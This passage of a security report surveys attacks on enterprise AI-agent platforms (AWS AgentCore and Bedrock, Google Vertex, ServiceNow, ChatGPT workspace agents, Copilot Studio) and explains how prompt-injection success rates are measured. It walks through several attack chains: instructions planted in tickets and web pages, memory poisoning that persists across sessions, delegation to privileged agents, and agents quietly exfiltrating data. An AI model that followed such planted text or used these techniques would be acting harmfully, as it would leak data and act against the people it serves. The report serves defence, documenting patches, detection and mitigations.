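
That warning is clear, but the toolkit made it easy to ignore. Developers could use it to get an agent running quickly, and because the role worked, they had no technical reason to replace it before putting the agent into production. Nobody has published a count of production agents that still use these roles. The warning also didn't change the roles that customers had already created, so they have to find and replace those themselves.

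Torkura says users should now move from the starter toolkit to the newer AgentCore CLI. He doesn't describe the roles the CLI creates, so customers who switch should still read them before putting an agent into production. He recommends limiting each role to the agent's own image repository and interpreter, and supplying identifiers when the agent starts instead of storing them in its image.

### Reading a role's credentials without the agent

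BeyondTrust examined what someone with an account in the customer's cloud could do to AgentCore. AWS's InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand operation runs commands with full administrator rights on an agent's machine. Anyone with permission to use it can read the execution role's credentials from the metadata service. The model never processes the request, so the owner's instructions and any guardrails have no effect.

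An attacker would first need an account with that permission, but the permission may be more widespread than administrators realise. AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes it, as does any customer-written policy that allows all AgentCore operations. A developer with either kind of policy effectively also has the permissions of every agent role reachable this way, and so does a criminal who steals the developer's account.

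Someone who can start a session in an AgentCore code interpreter or web browser can also reach the credentials of its execution role, if it has one. Nigel Sood of Sonrai Security independently documented the problem in code interpreters, which makes BeyondTrust's account more credible.

All of these routes use an agent, interpreter or browser that already exists, so the attacker gets whichever role it has. An attacker who can create a new one may get to choose a more powerful role. AWS requires a separate permission for this, PassRole, which lets an account assign a role to a service. BeyondTrust believes that most accidental privilege escalation happens because companies grant PassRole too widely.

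The attack does bypass the model and its guardrails, as BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged accounts, emphasises. But guardrails exist to control what the model does, and nobody should expect them to stop an administrator's command. BeyondTrust acknowledges that AWS's ordinary virtual machines have supplied credentials in much the same way for years. It reports no patch, and there may not be much to patch. AWS recommends withholding the command permission from anyone who doesn't need to run commands directly.

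BeyondTrust suggests blocking the command across the organisation for all but a short list of approved roles. Customers can also create interpreters and browsers without an execution role if the work doesn't need other AWS services, which leaves no credentials to steal. Runtimes must have a role, so the remaining protection is to limit that role's permissions. This is particularly important if a company started with AWS's default role and has since added permissions to it.

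### What the logs show

To detect these attacks on AgentCore, a customer first has to turn on an optional kind of logging called data events. By default, CloudTrail, AWS's record of account activity, shows when somebody creates an agent or an interpreter, but not when somebody runs commands in one or reads its memory.

Data events record who made a request, when, from which network address and to which agent, but not what the request contained. For runtimes, AWS automatically keeps a second log that includes the commands. BeyondTrust advises setting an alert for any command in that log that tries to reach the metadata service. Few legitimate commands need to contact the service directly, though an attacker could disguise the command.

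Customers have to set up the second log for code interpreters themselves. It records the program's output as well as its code, so it may contain the stolen credentials, which would still work until they expired. A company that turns on this log should restrict who can read it. AWS offers no log of what happens inside a browser session, so the alert can't cover browsers.

Changes to memory are also hard to investigate. Torkura turned on data events and found that AWS hides the text of each new entry, so the log could show that one agent had written to another's memory but not what it had written.

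### Do any of these attacks start with hostile text?

None of these five studies shows a complete route from hostile text to stolen credentials. In Unit 42's Vertex AI study and in Torkura's test, the researchers built the malicious agent themselves. Unit 42's AgentCore study assumes that an attacker has already compromised an agent and examines what happens next. The attacks described by BeyondTrust and by Shparaga and Hasson start with an account in the customer's cloud, so they require no prompt injection.

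BeyondTrust's earlier test of the AgentCore sandbox comes closest, because instructions in a file could lead the agent to run code that read the customer's storage with the interpreter's role. An attacker who gets that far can probably also request the role's credentials, since BeyondTrust has shown that code in an interpreter can read them. The missing step is therefore realistic for an agent that runs code the model writes, but much less so for one that can only call a few fixed tools.

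For most companies, the more immediate danger is probably an employee's or contractor's account that has more power over agents than anyone intended. The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker needs first:

| Study | What the attacker must already hold | What becomes reachable | What the provider changed | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, Vertex AI | Control of an agent's code; the researchers deployed it themselves | All storage buckets in the project, and some restricted Google images | Google revised its documentation and the deployment process; by August 2026 the default account was the same | Give each agent its own identity or a narrow service account |
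| Shparaga and Hasson, Agent Engine | A cloud account that can update an agent | Storage buckets, chat sessions and agents' memories | No fix announced; Google called it "working as intended" | Restrict who may update agents, and replace the default identity |
| Shparaga and Hasson, Ray | A cloud account with the Viewer role, and an existing Ray cluster | Read and write access to storage and BigQuery | No fix announced; Google gave the same answer | Remove access to Ray clusters from people who don't need it |
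| Unit 42, AgentCore; reproduced by Torkura | A compromised agent with the starter toolkit's role | Other agents' memories, code interpreters and runtimes, and every container image in the account | AWS added a warning to its documentation | Replace the toolkit's roles, and keep identifiers out of images |
| BeyondTrust, AgentCore | A cloud account that can run commands in an agent's runtime, or start an interpreter or browser session | Everything the execution role can access | No change reported; AWS advises restricting the command permission | Block the command for most accounts, narrow the roles, and turn on data events |

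## How does an attack spread to other agents or outlast a session?

Unit 42 found that AgentCore's starter toolkit gave agents overly broad permissions, which let one agent read another's memory. On some platforms, an attacker can reach a second agent even without overly broad permissions. If the agent that reads the attacker's text lacks the tool needed for a task, the platform looks for another agent that has it and passes the task on.

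### How one agent gives work to another

Suppose the insurer replaces its support agent with two. An intake agent reads and sorts incoming claims. A records agent can read and change any claim, but receives tasks only from other agents. When a customer writes that she has moved house, the intake agent can't change her address because it has no tool for that. The software that coordinates the agents compares the task with each agent's description and sends the request to the records agent.

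The records agent receives the intake agent's request in the part of its prompt where its tasks always appear, and the request may not show that its wording came from a customer. If hidden text in a claim form made the intake agent request another customer's file, that request would arrive in the same place and form, so the records agent's model would have little basis for treating it differently.

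A security review that examines each agent separately can miss this risk. The intake agent looks harmless because it can't open or change other claims, even though it reads text from strangers. The records agent has powerful tools but looks protected because no stranger can write to it. Together, they let a stranger's text reach those tools. A reviewer would do better to find out which agents can call each other and assess each connected group as a single agent with all the group's tools.

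Other platforms also support delegation. Unit 42 describes a multi-agent collaboration feature in Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service separate from AgentCore. ServiceNow lets customers connect outside agents through the Agent2Agent protocol (*Now Assist AI Agents release notes*, 2026), so a review may have to include those agents too.

### AppOmni's test on ServiceNow

In 2025, Aaron Costello tested delegation in Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features. He was then head of security research at AppOmni, which sells security for business software. He used two ready-made ServiceNow agents that were restricted to administrators. One categorised and summarised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update tickets and similar records.

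Costello also created an account for the attacker, which could file tickets but not read other people's. The attack then took four steps:

1. The attacker filed a ticket with instructions for agents in its description.
2. The administrator used the first agent on that ticket, as part of ordinary work.
3. The first agent had no tool for changing records, so the platform found the second agent and gave it the task.
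4. The second agent copied text from a ticket that the attacker couldn't open into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read it.

The stolen text never left ServiceNow, so a filter on outgoing mail or web addresses would not have detected the theft. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and to email record contents to an outside address.

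By default, a Now Assist agent has the permissions of the person who starts the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text it reads, so these agents ran with the administrator's permissions. ServiceNow's access rules had stopped the attacker from opening the other ticket directly, but they correctly allowed the administrator to open it. Only its tools therefore limited what the first agent could do. Running an agent with the user's credentials would have protected the insurer's fraud files from a curious clerk, but it did not prevent this attack.

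ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests. Three default settings made the delegation possible:

- **The model.** Both of the language models that customers could choose for these agents supported agent discovery, the feature that finds another agent for a task.
- **The team.** Agents can call only others in their team, but the platform automatically put all agents deployed to the same chat assistant into one team.
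- **Discoverability.** The platform marked each agent as discoverable when its maker published it.

Costello says the attack works only if the agents' tools also run without supervision. For any tool that changes records or sends email, Costello recommends supervised mode, so that the user sees each action before it happens. One system setting can override supervised mode, but ServiceNow leaves that setting off by default.

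He also recommends dividing agents into teams by task. If the ticket-sorting and record-management agents had been in different teams, the platform couldn't have passed the task between them. An attacker could still use an injection to misuse any tools that remained in the first agent's team.

AppOmni sells AgentGuard, which monitors ServiceNow agents for this kind of attack. It announced the product on November 19, 2025 (AppOmni, 2025), and Costello promotes it repeatedly in his article. But his two main fixes use settings that ServiceNow customers already have.

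### Is agent discovery still on by default?

The Hacker News (2025) reported that ServiceNow told AppOmni the agents were behaving as intended, and that ServiceNow updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reported that the company also emailed customers about communication between agents and credited Costello. When that article appeared in February 2026, the feature was still on by default.

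Costello told AdExchanger that the only real fix was to involve a person, and acknowledged that this would defeat much of the purpose of automation. He argued that customers should at least have to turn the feature on themselves. An administrator who publishes two agents to the same assistant hasn't necessarily decided that one may call the other, and AppOmni says customers often don't realise that the platform has grouped them. ServiceNow can reasonably reply that delegation makes a set of specialised agents useful. If the feature were opt-in, customers who want delegation would have to change a setting, which seems a small inconvenience for making the choice deliberate.

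ServiceNow's later documentation doesn't make clear whether the default has changed. In its March 2026 release notes, ServiceNow announced that newly activated systems would deny access to agents unless an administrator allowed it. This wouldn't have stopped Costello's attack, because only the administrator could use his agents anyway. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* (March 2026) describes a switch that makes each agent discoverable but doesn't give its default position. In ServiceNow's *Changes to Brazil features and products* (2026), updated on November 19, the entry for the agent-building tool covers a redesigned setup process but no change to discovery. Customers should therefore check the setting for each agent. The setting may have a new name, because ServiceNow is replacing the Now Assist brand with ServiceNow Otto.

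Customers can also limit the permissions that a misled agent inherits. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explains that whoever builds an agent must choose whether it runs as a "dynamic user", with the permissions of the person who calls it, or as an "AI user", with an account of its own. For dynamic users, ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* (2026) describes role masking, in which the administrator lists the roles that the agent needs and the agent gets only those that its caller also holds.

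Role masking would probably have stopped Costello's agents from making anyone an administrator, as long as the list left out the roles that allow this. It might not have stopped the copying between tickets, because an agent that manages tickets has to be able to read and change them. An agent that runs as an AI user can't have role masking. It gets every role assigned to its account, even when the employee who calls it has hardly any.

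### How a conversation becomes memory

Costello's planted ticket affects an agent only when the agent reads it. If an agent has long-term memory, an attacker's text can also affect later conversations, even if nobody mentions the original page or document.

A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations by itself, so the platform has to save information from them and add it to later prompts. Unit 42 (2025) explains how Amazon Bedrock Agents does this when a customer turns memory on. When the user closes a session or it times out, the platform sends the conversation to a model with instructions to summarise the user's goals and the agent's actions. It stores the summary for up to 365 days under an identifier, usually a separate one for each user, and adds it to the agent's system instructions when the user returns.

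Summarising a session can give an attacker's text more influence than it had at first. A web page enters the original conversation as a tool result. If the summary repeats an instruction from that page, the instruction appears in the next session in the same part of the prompt as the owner's rules.

### Unit 42's test on Amazon Bedrock Agents

Unit 42 built a travel assistant that could read websites and book, look up and cancel trips. The researchers turned on memory and gave each user a separate store, so an attack on one user wouldn't affect the others. They used AWS's Nova Premier model and default prompt templates, but left off Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's optional filters for prompts and answers.

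The attacker had no account. They prepared a web page with hidden instructions and persuaded a user to give its address to the assistant, so this wasn't a zero-click attack.

The assistant fetched the page and answered normally. The hidden text was aimed at the model that would later write the summary, and it imitated the platform's formatting so that the model would treat it as part of the summarising instructions. When the session ended, the model included both the user's real goals and the attacker's instructions in the summary, and the platform saved the summary.

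A few days later, the user asked the assistant to book another trip. It made the booking correctly, but it also sent the booking details to the attacker by adding them to a web address on the attacker's server and requesting that address with its web-reading tool. Nothing in the chat revealed the request. The instructions were already in memory, so the attack worked even though the user hadn't mentioned the malicious page in this session, and taking the page offline would not have stopped it.

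The platform let text from a web page into the summary and then treated the summary as trustworthy. The web-reading tool could also contact any server, so the attacker could use it to bring in malicious text and to send data out. An allowlist for that tool would normally have blocked both.

AWS welcomed the research but said customers could easily reduce the risk with existing features, and that Guardrails with its prompt-attack policy gave effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that the test didn't expose a flaw in Bedrock itself and that AWS's built-in protections can stop this attack. But its article doesn't describe a test with those protections on, so it isn't evidence of how well they work. Unit 42 also recommends AWS's pre-processing prompt, which has a model check whether the user's input is safe. It is less clear how this would help, since the user's input was only a link and the attacker's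 instructions were on the linked page.

Unit 42's owner, Palo Alto Networks, sells a filter that competes with Guardrails, and Unit 42 recommends both in its article. Unit 42 tested without any filter, which made the attack easier, but it states this openly and calls the setup "minimally protected".

### How often planted memories take effect

Unit 42's demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often. To measure that, researchers divide the attack into stages. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) uses three stages, which are writing (the attacker's information gets into memory), retrieval (the system brings it up for a later request) and use (it changes what the agent does). The attacker needs all three, so a high success rate for writing alone may greatly overstate the danger.

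*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attacks from start to finish, with a separate program choosing which memories to retrieve. When the later request was related to the attacker's goal, attacks meant to change a model's behaviour succeeded in 41% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the model. Attacks meant to make an agent take an action succeeded in 3% to 66%. When the request was unrelated, the rates fell to at most 1% and 5% respectively.

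Retrieval explains much of the difference. In the tests of agents' actions, the program retrieved the planted memory for 94% to 98% of related requests but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. Bedrock Agents wouldn't give users this partial protection, because it puts the stored summaries into every new session.

The same study tested whether memories could be planted in assistants that people already use. This worked in 24 of 25 cases each for ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 22 of 25 for Kimi K2.6. These figures measure only whether the memory was written, so the attacker may not be able to control the assistant's later actions as often.

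An attack called MemGhost avoided the retrieval problem by writing to files that the agent loads at the start of every session. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in which a single email had to plant a false memory, keep the change out of the agent's reply and influence a later session. Across 56 test cases, this worked in 87.5% of runs when OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, used GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% when an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software used Sonnet 4.6.

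The OpenClaw agent was checking email in the background, so the attack could plant the memory without anyone clicking on anything or making a request. The attack generally succeeded less often when a user could see the agent's reply. The tests started with the email already in the inbox, so they don't show whether a spam filter would have stopped it. Both targets were personal agents. A company's agent would be similarly exposed only if it could change its own memory while processing a stranger's email.

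One of the false memories was that a bank had raised the user's daily transfer limit. Such a memory is harder to filter than an instruction because it looks like a fact the agent should remember. The insurer's agent might similarly store a false note that a repair company had changed its bank account. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

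Some earlier results probably exaggerated the danger. An attack called MINJA plants memories in an agent just by sending it queries. Its developers claimed that this worked over 95% of the time, and that it changed the agent's later behaviour over 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that their tests mostly used idealised conditions.

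Delayed effects also make these attacks difficult to detect. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes 2,614 simulated attacks that its writer studied with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. Some attacks changed memory gradually, and others waited for a particular trigger. Both kinds could pass checks of individual steps because the harm appeared only in later interactions. A company investigating a suspicious action may therefore need to know which stored memory influenced it and which earlier session created that memory. If the memory was planted, the company has to delete it as well as block the page or email it came from.

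## Can an attacker take over or create an agent without hidden instructions?

Yes. An agent-building platform is also a website with logins and links, a set of interfaces that other programs call, and a build system that turns customers' code into running agents. Such software had well-known security flaws long before language models existed. An attacker who exploits one in an agent platform may be able to do everything the agent is allowed to do, without planting text in a record or a memory.

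### A link that built its own agent

ChatGPT workspace agents, OpenAI's version of organisational agents, work with services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive and can run on a schedule. An employee creates one by describing it in a chat-based builder, then reviews the result, decides which actions need approval, tests the agent and publishes it.

An attack called AgentForger did all this with one click. It is a form of cross-site request forgery, an old attack on websites. Once someone has logged in to a site, their browser attaches proof of the login to later requests. This proof shows whose browser sent a request, but not whether that person meant to send it. If opening a link is enough to change something on the site, an attacker can make that change in a logged-in user's name by getting them to click the link. Developers usually prevent this by requiring requests to include a secret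 value that only the site's own pages contain, or by asking the user to confirm.

Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* describes an attack on OpenAI's agent builder. A link to the genuine chatgpt.com address could include the first message to the builder. When an employee opened the link, the page submitted that message as soon as it loaded. Zenity's message described a complete agent. The builder attached services that the employee had already connected to ChatGPT, so no new consent screen appeared. It turned off the approval that Outlook actions normally required, published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. It also started the agent in preview mode, which ran on the employee's real accounts.

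On each run, the agent looked for emails from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and emailed back the results. These emails weren't prompt injections in the usual sense, because the agent was configured to obey that sender.

The attacker needed an employee who was logged in to ChatGPT, could use workspace agents, had connected at least one service and would click the link. The employee didn't have to do anything after the click. In the tests in Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2*, the agent sent the attacker a map of the organisation's people and projects, a board presentation about planned job cuts, a staff list with pay details, and passwords from Slack messages. It also messaged colleagues on Teams under the employee's name and directed them to a fake login page.

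SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* describes the agent as completely invisible to the victim organisation, given certain preconditions. That seems too strong, because the click opened the builder in the employee's own browser. An attentive employee could have seen it working, even if few would have understood it.

Zenity reported the flaw on June 4, 2026. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on June 8 by removing the part of the link that carried the message. Zenity announced this on July 23 in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026). TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* adds that no abuse was detected.

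Zenity identified a second cause: the builder could change approval settings in response to a chat message. Neither Zenity nor The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that this has changed. A safer design would let employees switch off approvals only on a separate settings page that the builder can't operate. The fix presumably didn't remove existing agents, so a company that used workspace agents before June 8 has reason to look for any that nobody remembers making.

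### One secret for every customer

AgentForger used a real employee's login. BodySnatcher, which AppOmni's Aaron Costello found in ServiceNow in October 2025, needed no login at all.

ServiceNow's Virtual Agent is an older chatbot that follows fixed scripts. Companies can connect it to Slack or Teams, so ServiceNow has to check both which program sent a message and which employee wrote it. The program proves its identity with a secret, much like a password. ServiceNow can then automatically link the writer to a ServiceNow account.

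Both checks were weak on the new channels that ServiceNow had added for AI agents. The channels used the same secret on every customer's system, and the automatic link required only an email address, with no password or second factor. An outsider who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore send messages as that administrator without going through the customer's single sign-on.

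Costello considers the impersonation alone a fairly minor problem. The replies went to an address the attacker couldn't read, so an attacker could at most send support staff a misleading request. But he found that a message on these channels could also start any active agent that the impersonated person was allowed to use, including agents the company had never deployed to a chat channel. ServiceNow had given every customer of its Now Assist AI Agents application an example agent that could create records in any table. In his proof of concept, Costello had this agent create a user account and give it the administrator role. He then used the ordinary password reset to get into the account.

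The tool that created the records was in supervised mode, so the agent asked for confirmation before each step. Costello couldn't see the question, but he could guess when it would come and sent the approval in the administrator's name. He recommends supervised mode as a defence against planted tickets, because a genuine administrator would see each action first. It didn't stop this attack because the platform accepted Costello as the administrator, which let him approve his own request.

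ServiceNow fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, on October 30, a week after AppOmni reported it, by changing the secret and removing the example agent. It scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. In its advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, ServiceNow said it had updated most of the systems it hosts and supplied updates to customers who run their own. Red Hot Cyber reports that ServiceNow said it knew of no exploitation against customers. The assessment attached to GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, a public record of the flaw, lists none either.

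AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but that ranking is hard to check, and the article also promotes AppOmni's product for protecting ServiceNow agents. Costello's account does support the narrower claim that agents make ordinary flaws worse. The same impersonation that led to a misleading message without an agent gave the attacker full control of the system when an agent was involved.

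Customers can recreate the weakness in integrations they build themselves. Costello advises them to require a second factor when linking accounts, to review agents before release, and to switch off agents that nobody has used for 90 days. The last step is easy to overlook because an agent that isn't on any channel looks harmless.

ServiceNow has since had other conventional flaws. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18886* (2026), it fixed one in August 2026 that could let someone without a login create or change data on its AI platform, and again knew of no attacks that had used it. NHS Digital's *ServiceNow Releases Security Advisory for Critical Vulnerabilities* lists others from that summer, including a code injection flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.

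### Consent to the wrong program

In CoPhish, the attacker builds the agent and uses it as bait. The victim's own agents play no part.

The attack depends on OAuth consent. When a new program requests permission to read an employee's mail, Microsoft's login service shows a page that lists the permissions requested. If the employee accepts, the program gets a token that lets it use those permissions without the employee's password. Criminals have long registered their own programs and tricked people into granting them permissions.

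Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) shows how Copilot Studio could make the trick more convincing. The researchers built an agent with a public demonstration page, which Microsoft hosts at a microsoft.com address. The page looked much like Microsoft's own Copilot and had a login button that led to the consent page for the attacker's program. After the victim accepted and copied a code into the chat, the agent sent the token to the attacker from Microsoft's servers, so the victim's network traffic showed no connection to the attacker.

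An attacker could target two groups:

- **Ordinary employees.** The attacker first needed an account in the same organisation, in order to register the program there. At the time, an employee could then give it access to mail, chats, calendars and notes.
- **Application administrators.** These people can approve programs for the organisation. An attacker with no account there could ask one of them for any permission that a program can use on a person's behalf.

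In both cases, the victim had to open the link, log in and accept, so the attack was not zero-click. Datadog used a test account and reports no real victims.

The attack succeeded because the employee misjudged who was asking. TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked* reports that Microsoft called CoPhish social engineering and promised product changes. That description is accurate, but people are told to judge a link by its address, and this link's address belonged to Microsoft.

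In July 2025, Microsoft stopped ordinary employees from approving access to files and SharePoint sites. It announced that a further change in late October would also stop them from approving access to mail, chats and calendars, but not notes. Neither change protects application administrators, because the policy doesn't apply to them. Datadog recommends setting a stricter consent policy, banning employees from registering their own programs, and warning administrators about what they can approve.

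Datadog, which sells monitoring software, also recommends watching the logs for new agents and for changes to an agent's login steps. This helps only if Microsoft records those changes. In a later post, Datadog Security Labs said Microsoft was still not consistently logging two of the four kinds of event the lab had reported to it.

### Running a tool without the model

The ready-made agent loop in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, called the harness, should run a tool only when the model requests it. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) reports that if the caller's last message was formatted as a tool call, the harness could run that tool without going through the model. It didn't check whether the call came from the model or the caller.

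The attacker needed permission to call the harness. Suppose the insurer lets a repair company's software ask an agent about the company's own repair jobs. The repair company could have named the claims tool in its request and entered any claim number. The insurer's instructions and any filter on the model's input would not have stopped this, because the request would not have reached the model.

AWS points out that the caller could run only the tools set up on that harness, so if the claims tool itself had returned only the logged-in caller's jobs, the repair company would have gained almost nothing. For tools behind the gateway, AgentCore's policy checks would presumably have worked too, since they inspect the call after the loop has sent it.

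Poor input checking also caused a flaw in AgentCore's Python library, in a function that installs extra software packages in a code interpreter. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) explains that the function checked package names against an incomplete list of forbidden patterns. A specially written name could make it download software from an outsider's server or expose files in the sandbox. The attack worked only if an application passed outside text to the function. AWS advises developers who can't upgrade to allow only a fixed list of packages, which is safer than listing every dangerous name.

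### Code from somebody else's storage

CVE-2026-4269 was a vulnerability in AgentCore's starter toolkit, the same program that created overly broad roles. The toolkit used Amazon's S3 storage when building an agent but didn't check who owned that storage. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), a remote attacker could insert code during the build, and the code would then run in the customer's agent.

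AWS doesn't describe the steps of the attack in its bulletin, but NIST's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026) classifies the flaw under both unverified ownership and predictable identifiers, which together suggest a familiar attack. S3 customers have traditionally drawn their bucket names from one shared pool, so two customers can't use the same name. If a program builds its bucket names by a fixed rule, an attacker can work out a name and claim it first. The program then uses the attacker's bucket as if it were the customer's, and the attacker can swap the code inside.

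If that is how it worked, the attacker only needed a customer to build an agent with the old toolkit, and didn't need an account in the customer's cloud. The code would have run with the agent's execution role. If that was the default role Unit 42 examined, the attacker could also have reached other agents' memories.

Upgrading the toolkit fixes the problem for agents built afterwards. An agent already built from altered code would presumably keep running that code, so affected customers should also rebuild their agents.

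### Changing an agent with permissions someone already has

In the last group of attacks, the software works as designed, but the customer has failed to put a check in place. Eli Shparaga of XM Cyber, who also studied Google's service agents, describes eight of these attacks in an article his company contributed to The Hacker News (2026). Each starts with an account in the customer's AWS cloud that has some permission over Amazon Bedrock, the service for building applications on language models, or over something connected to it.

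The most direct attacks change what an agent does. An attacker with permission to edit an agent can rewrite its instructions or attach a new tool. One who can edit only the small program behind an existing tool can put malicious code there without changing the agent's configuration. Many companies also share prompt templates between agents. Changing a template affects every agent that uses it without anyone redeploying them, so monitoring for new deployments may miss the change.

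Other permissions let an attacker weaken the safeguards around an agent, for example by lowering the thresholds of Bedrock's guardrails or deleting the guardrails. Bedrock also has "flows", fixed sequences of steps that can include a condition, such as a limit on who may make a request. Someone with permission to edit a flow can remove that condition. Following the advice to put payments and deletions into fixed steps that no model interprets therefore helps protect against a misled model, but not against a person who can edit those steps.

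The remaining attacks leave the agent unchanged. An attacker can send the logs of everyone's prompts to the attacker's own storage, delete logs that would reveal misuse, or directly read the documents an agent uses. An attacker with access to stored passwords may also get into the systems those documents come from, such as SharePoint.

Some of the starting permissions that Shparaga calls low-level are already powerful, such as the right to decrypt a stored password or change a production agent. His point is stronger if it is about how companies think of these permissions. An administrator might let a contractor edit prompt templates, thinking of it as copywriting, without realising that the contractor can now steer an agent that reads claims.

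In a conference talk, Parizer and Peleg (2026) similarly advise customers to keep the permissions for running an agent separate from those for deploying one, so that a hijacked agent can't change itself or its neighbours. They are researchers at Varonis, which, like XM Cyber, sells security products. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent or Action Group Manipulation*, a guide to detecting changes to agents, recommends limiting the right to edit agents to a few administrative roles. If someone makes an unauthorised change, it recommends restoring a known good version of the agent and replacing the credentials that person used.

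The vendors repaired some of the flaws on their own servers and left others for customers to deal with:

| Case | What was affected | Repair | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForger | ChatGPT workspace agents until June 8, 2026 | OpenAI changed its service | None detected, according to TechRadar |
| BodySnatcher | Now Assist AI Agents 5.0.24–5.1.17 and 5.2.0–5.2.18; Virtual Agent API up to 3.15.1 and 4.0.0–4.0.3 | Customers who run their own systems need at least 5.1.18 or 5.2.19, and 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 | ServiceNow knew of none |
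| CoPhish | Microsoft accounts whose users can approve a program; no version number | Microsoft tightened the rules for ordinary employees; customers must protect administrators | Datadog reports only its own demonstration |
| CVE-2026-18830 | AgentCore harness before July 31, 2026 | AWS changed its service | No statement in the bulletin |
| CVE-2026-12530 | AgentCore Python library from 1.1.3 until 1.6.1 | Customers must upgrade to 1.6.1 | No statement in the bulletin |
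| CVE-2026-4269 | Starter toolkit before 0.1.13, for builds after September 24, 2025 | Customers must upgrade to 0.1.13 | No statement in the bulletin |
| XM Cyber's attacks | Bedrock accounts with broad editing permissions | No patch; customers must restrict permissions | XM Cyber reports none |

The GCVE record for BodySnatcher lists 5.0.26 as the first affected version, while AppOmni lists 5.0.24. The difference hardly matters because customers with either version need the same update.

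### Would a more resistant model have stopped these attacks?

A model that resists prompt injection ignores instructions from anyone but its owner and user. That resistance would not have stopped CoPhish, CVE-2026-18830 or CVE-2026-4269, because none of them depended on a model's decisions. In CoPhish the victim pressed a button, in CVE-2026-18830 the harness bypassed the model, and in CVE-2026-4269 the altered toolkit build ran as ordinary code.

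It would not have stopped XM Cyber's attacks either. Some don't involve the model. In the others, the attacker edits the owner's instructions or tools, so a model that followed its owner more faithfully would also follow the attacker's edits more faithfully.

AgentForger and BodySnatcher are closer cases, because a model read the attacker's request and acted on it. But in both, the platform had already labelled the request as coming from a genuine user. A more cautious model might have refused to turn off approvals or create an administrator, but it would also sometimes have refused employees with good reason to ask. The ServiceNow agent did ask for confirmation, but that didn't help.

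The flaw in the Python library is a partial exception. If an application let the model choose which packages to install, hostile text in a document could have influenced its choice, and a model that resisted such text would have made this less likely. But an outsider who could type the package name into the application directly wouldn't have needed to mislead the model.

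## How often do attacks succeed when they are measured?

When an attack depends on misleading a model, testers can repeat it and count how often it works. Published success rates for a single attempt range from zero to just over 50%. Models differ, but much of the spread comes from differences between the tests. A company therefore can't use a rate without knowing what the testers counted.

### What counts as a success

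A success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, so it depends on what counts as a success. Suppose a tester sends the insurer's support agent 200 hostile emails. Four of them make the agent look up another customer's claim, and in one of those four cases it also emails the claim to the tester. The success rate is 2% if a lookup counts as a success, and 0.5% if only theft does.

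*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public attack competition that generally counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, but it also hid the action from the user in only about half of those, so its official rate was 8.5%. Concealment matters when a user reads the agent's answers. Nobody watches the insurer's agent as it works through its mailbox, so the 16% figure would be more relevant to the insurer.

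The attacker's knowledge also affects the success rate. Participants in that competition could read the whole conversation leading up to the planted text, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. An outsider who emails the insurer starts without this information, although Zenity's researchers got much of it from their replica with two emails. Some tests use a fixed list of old attacks, which an up-to-date model may resist more easily than an attack adapted to its defences.

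Success rates also depend on whether testers attack the model alone or a finished product with safeguards around it. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's May 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without the added safeguards and 0.5% with them. A company that runs the same model on a platform without equivalent safeguards can't rely on the 0.5% figure.

### One attempt and a hundred attempts

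An attacker can easily send more emails, so the success rate for a single attempt can look more reassuring than it should. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

Real attack attempts aren't independent of one another. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5 with strong attacks, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independent attempts would have raised the rate from 4.7% to about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

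The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others, so extra attempts mostly help against the weak ones. Suppose attacks succeed in 2% of attempts on half of a test's scenarios and never succeed on the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 1%. After a hundred attempts on each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in about 87% of the weak scenarios and none of the strong ones, or about 43% overall. If every scenario had the same 1% success rate, the overall figure would be about 63%.

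An attacker who gets replies can use them to improve the next email, so later attempts may succeed more often than the first. But the company may also notice the attempts and block the sender. Testers therefore can't reliably calculate the chance of success over a hundred attempts from the chance for a single attempt, so they have to make all hundred.

### The 2025 competition

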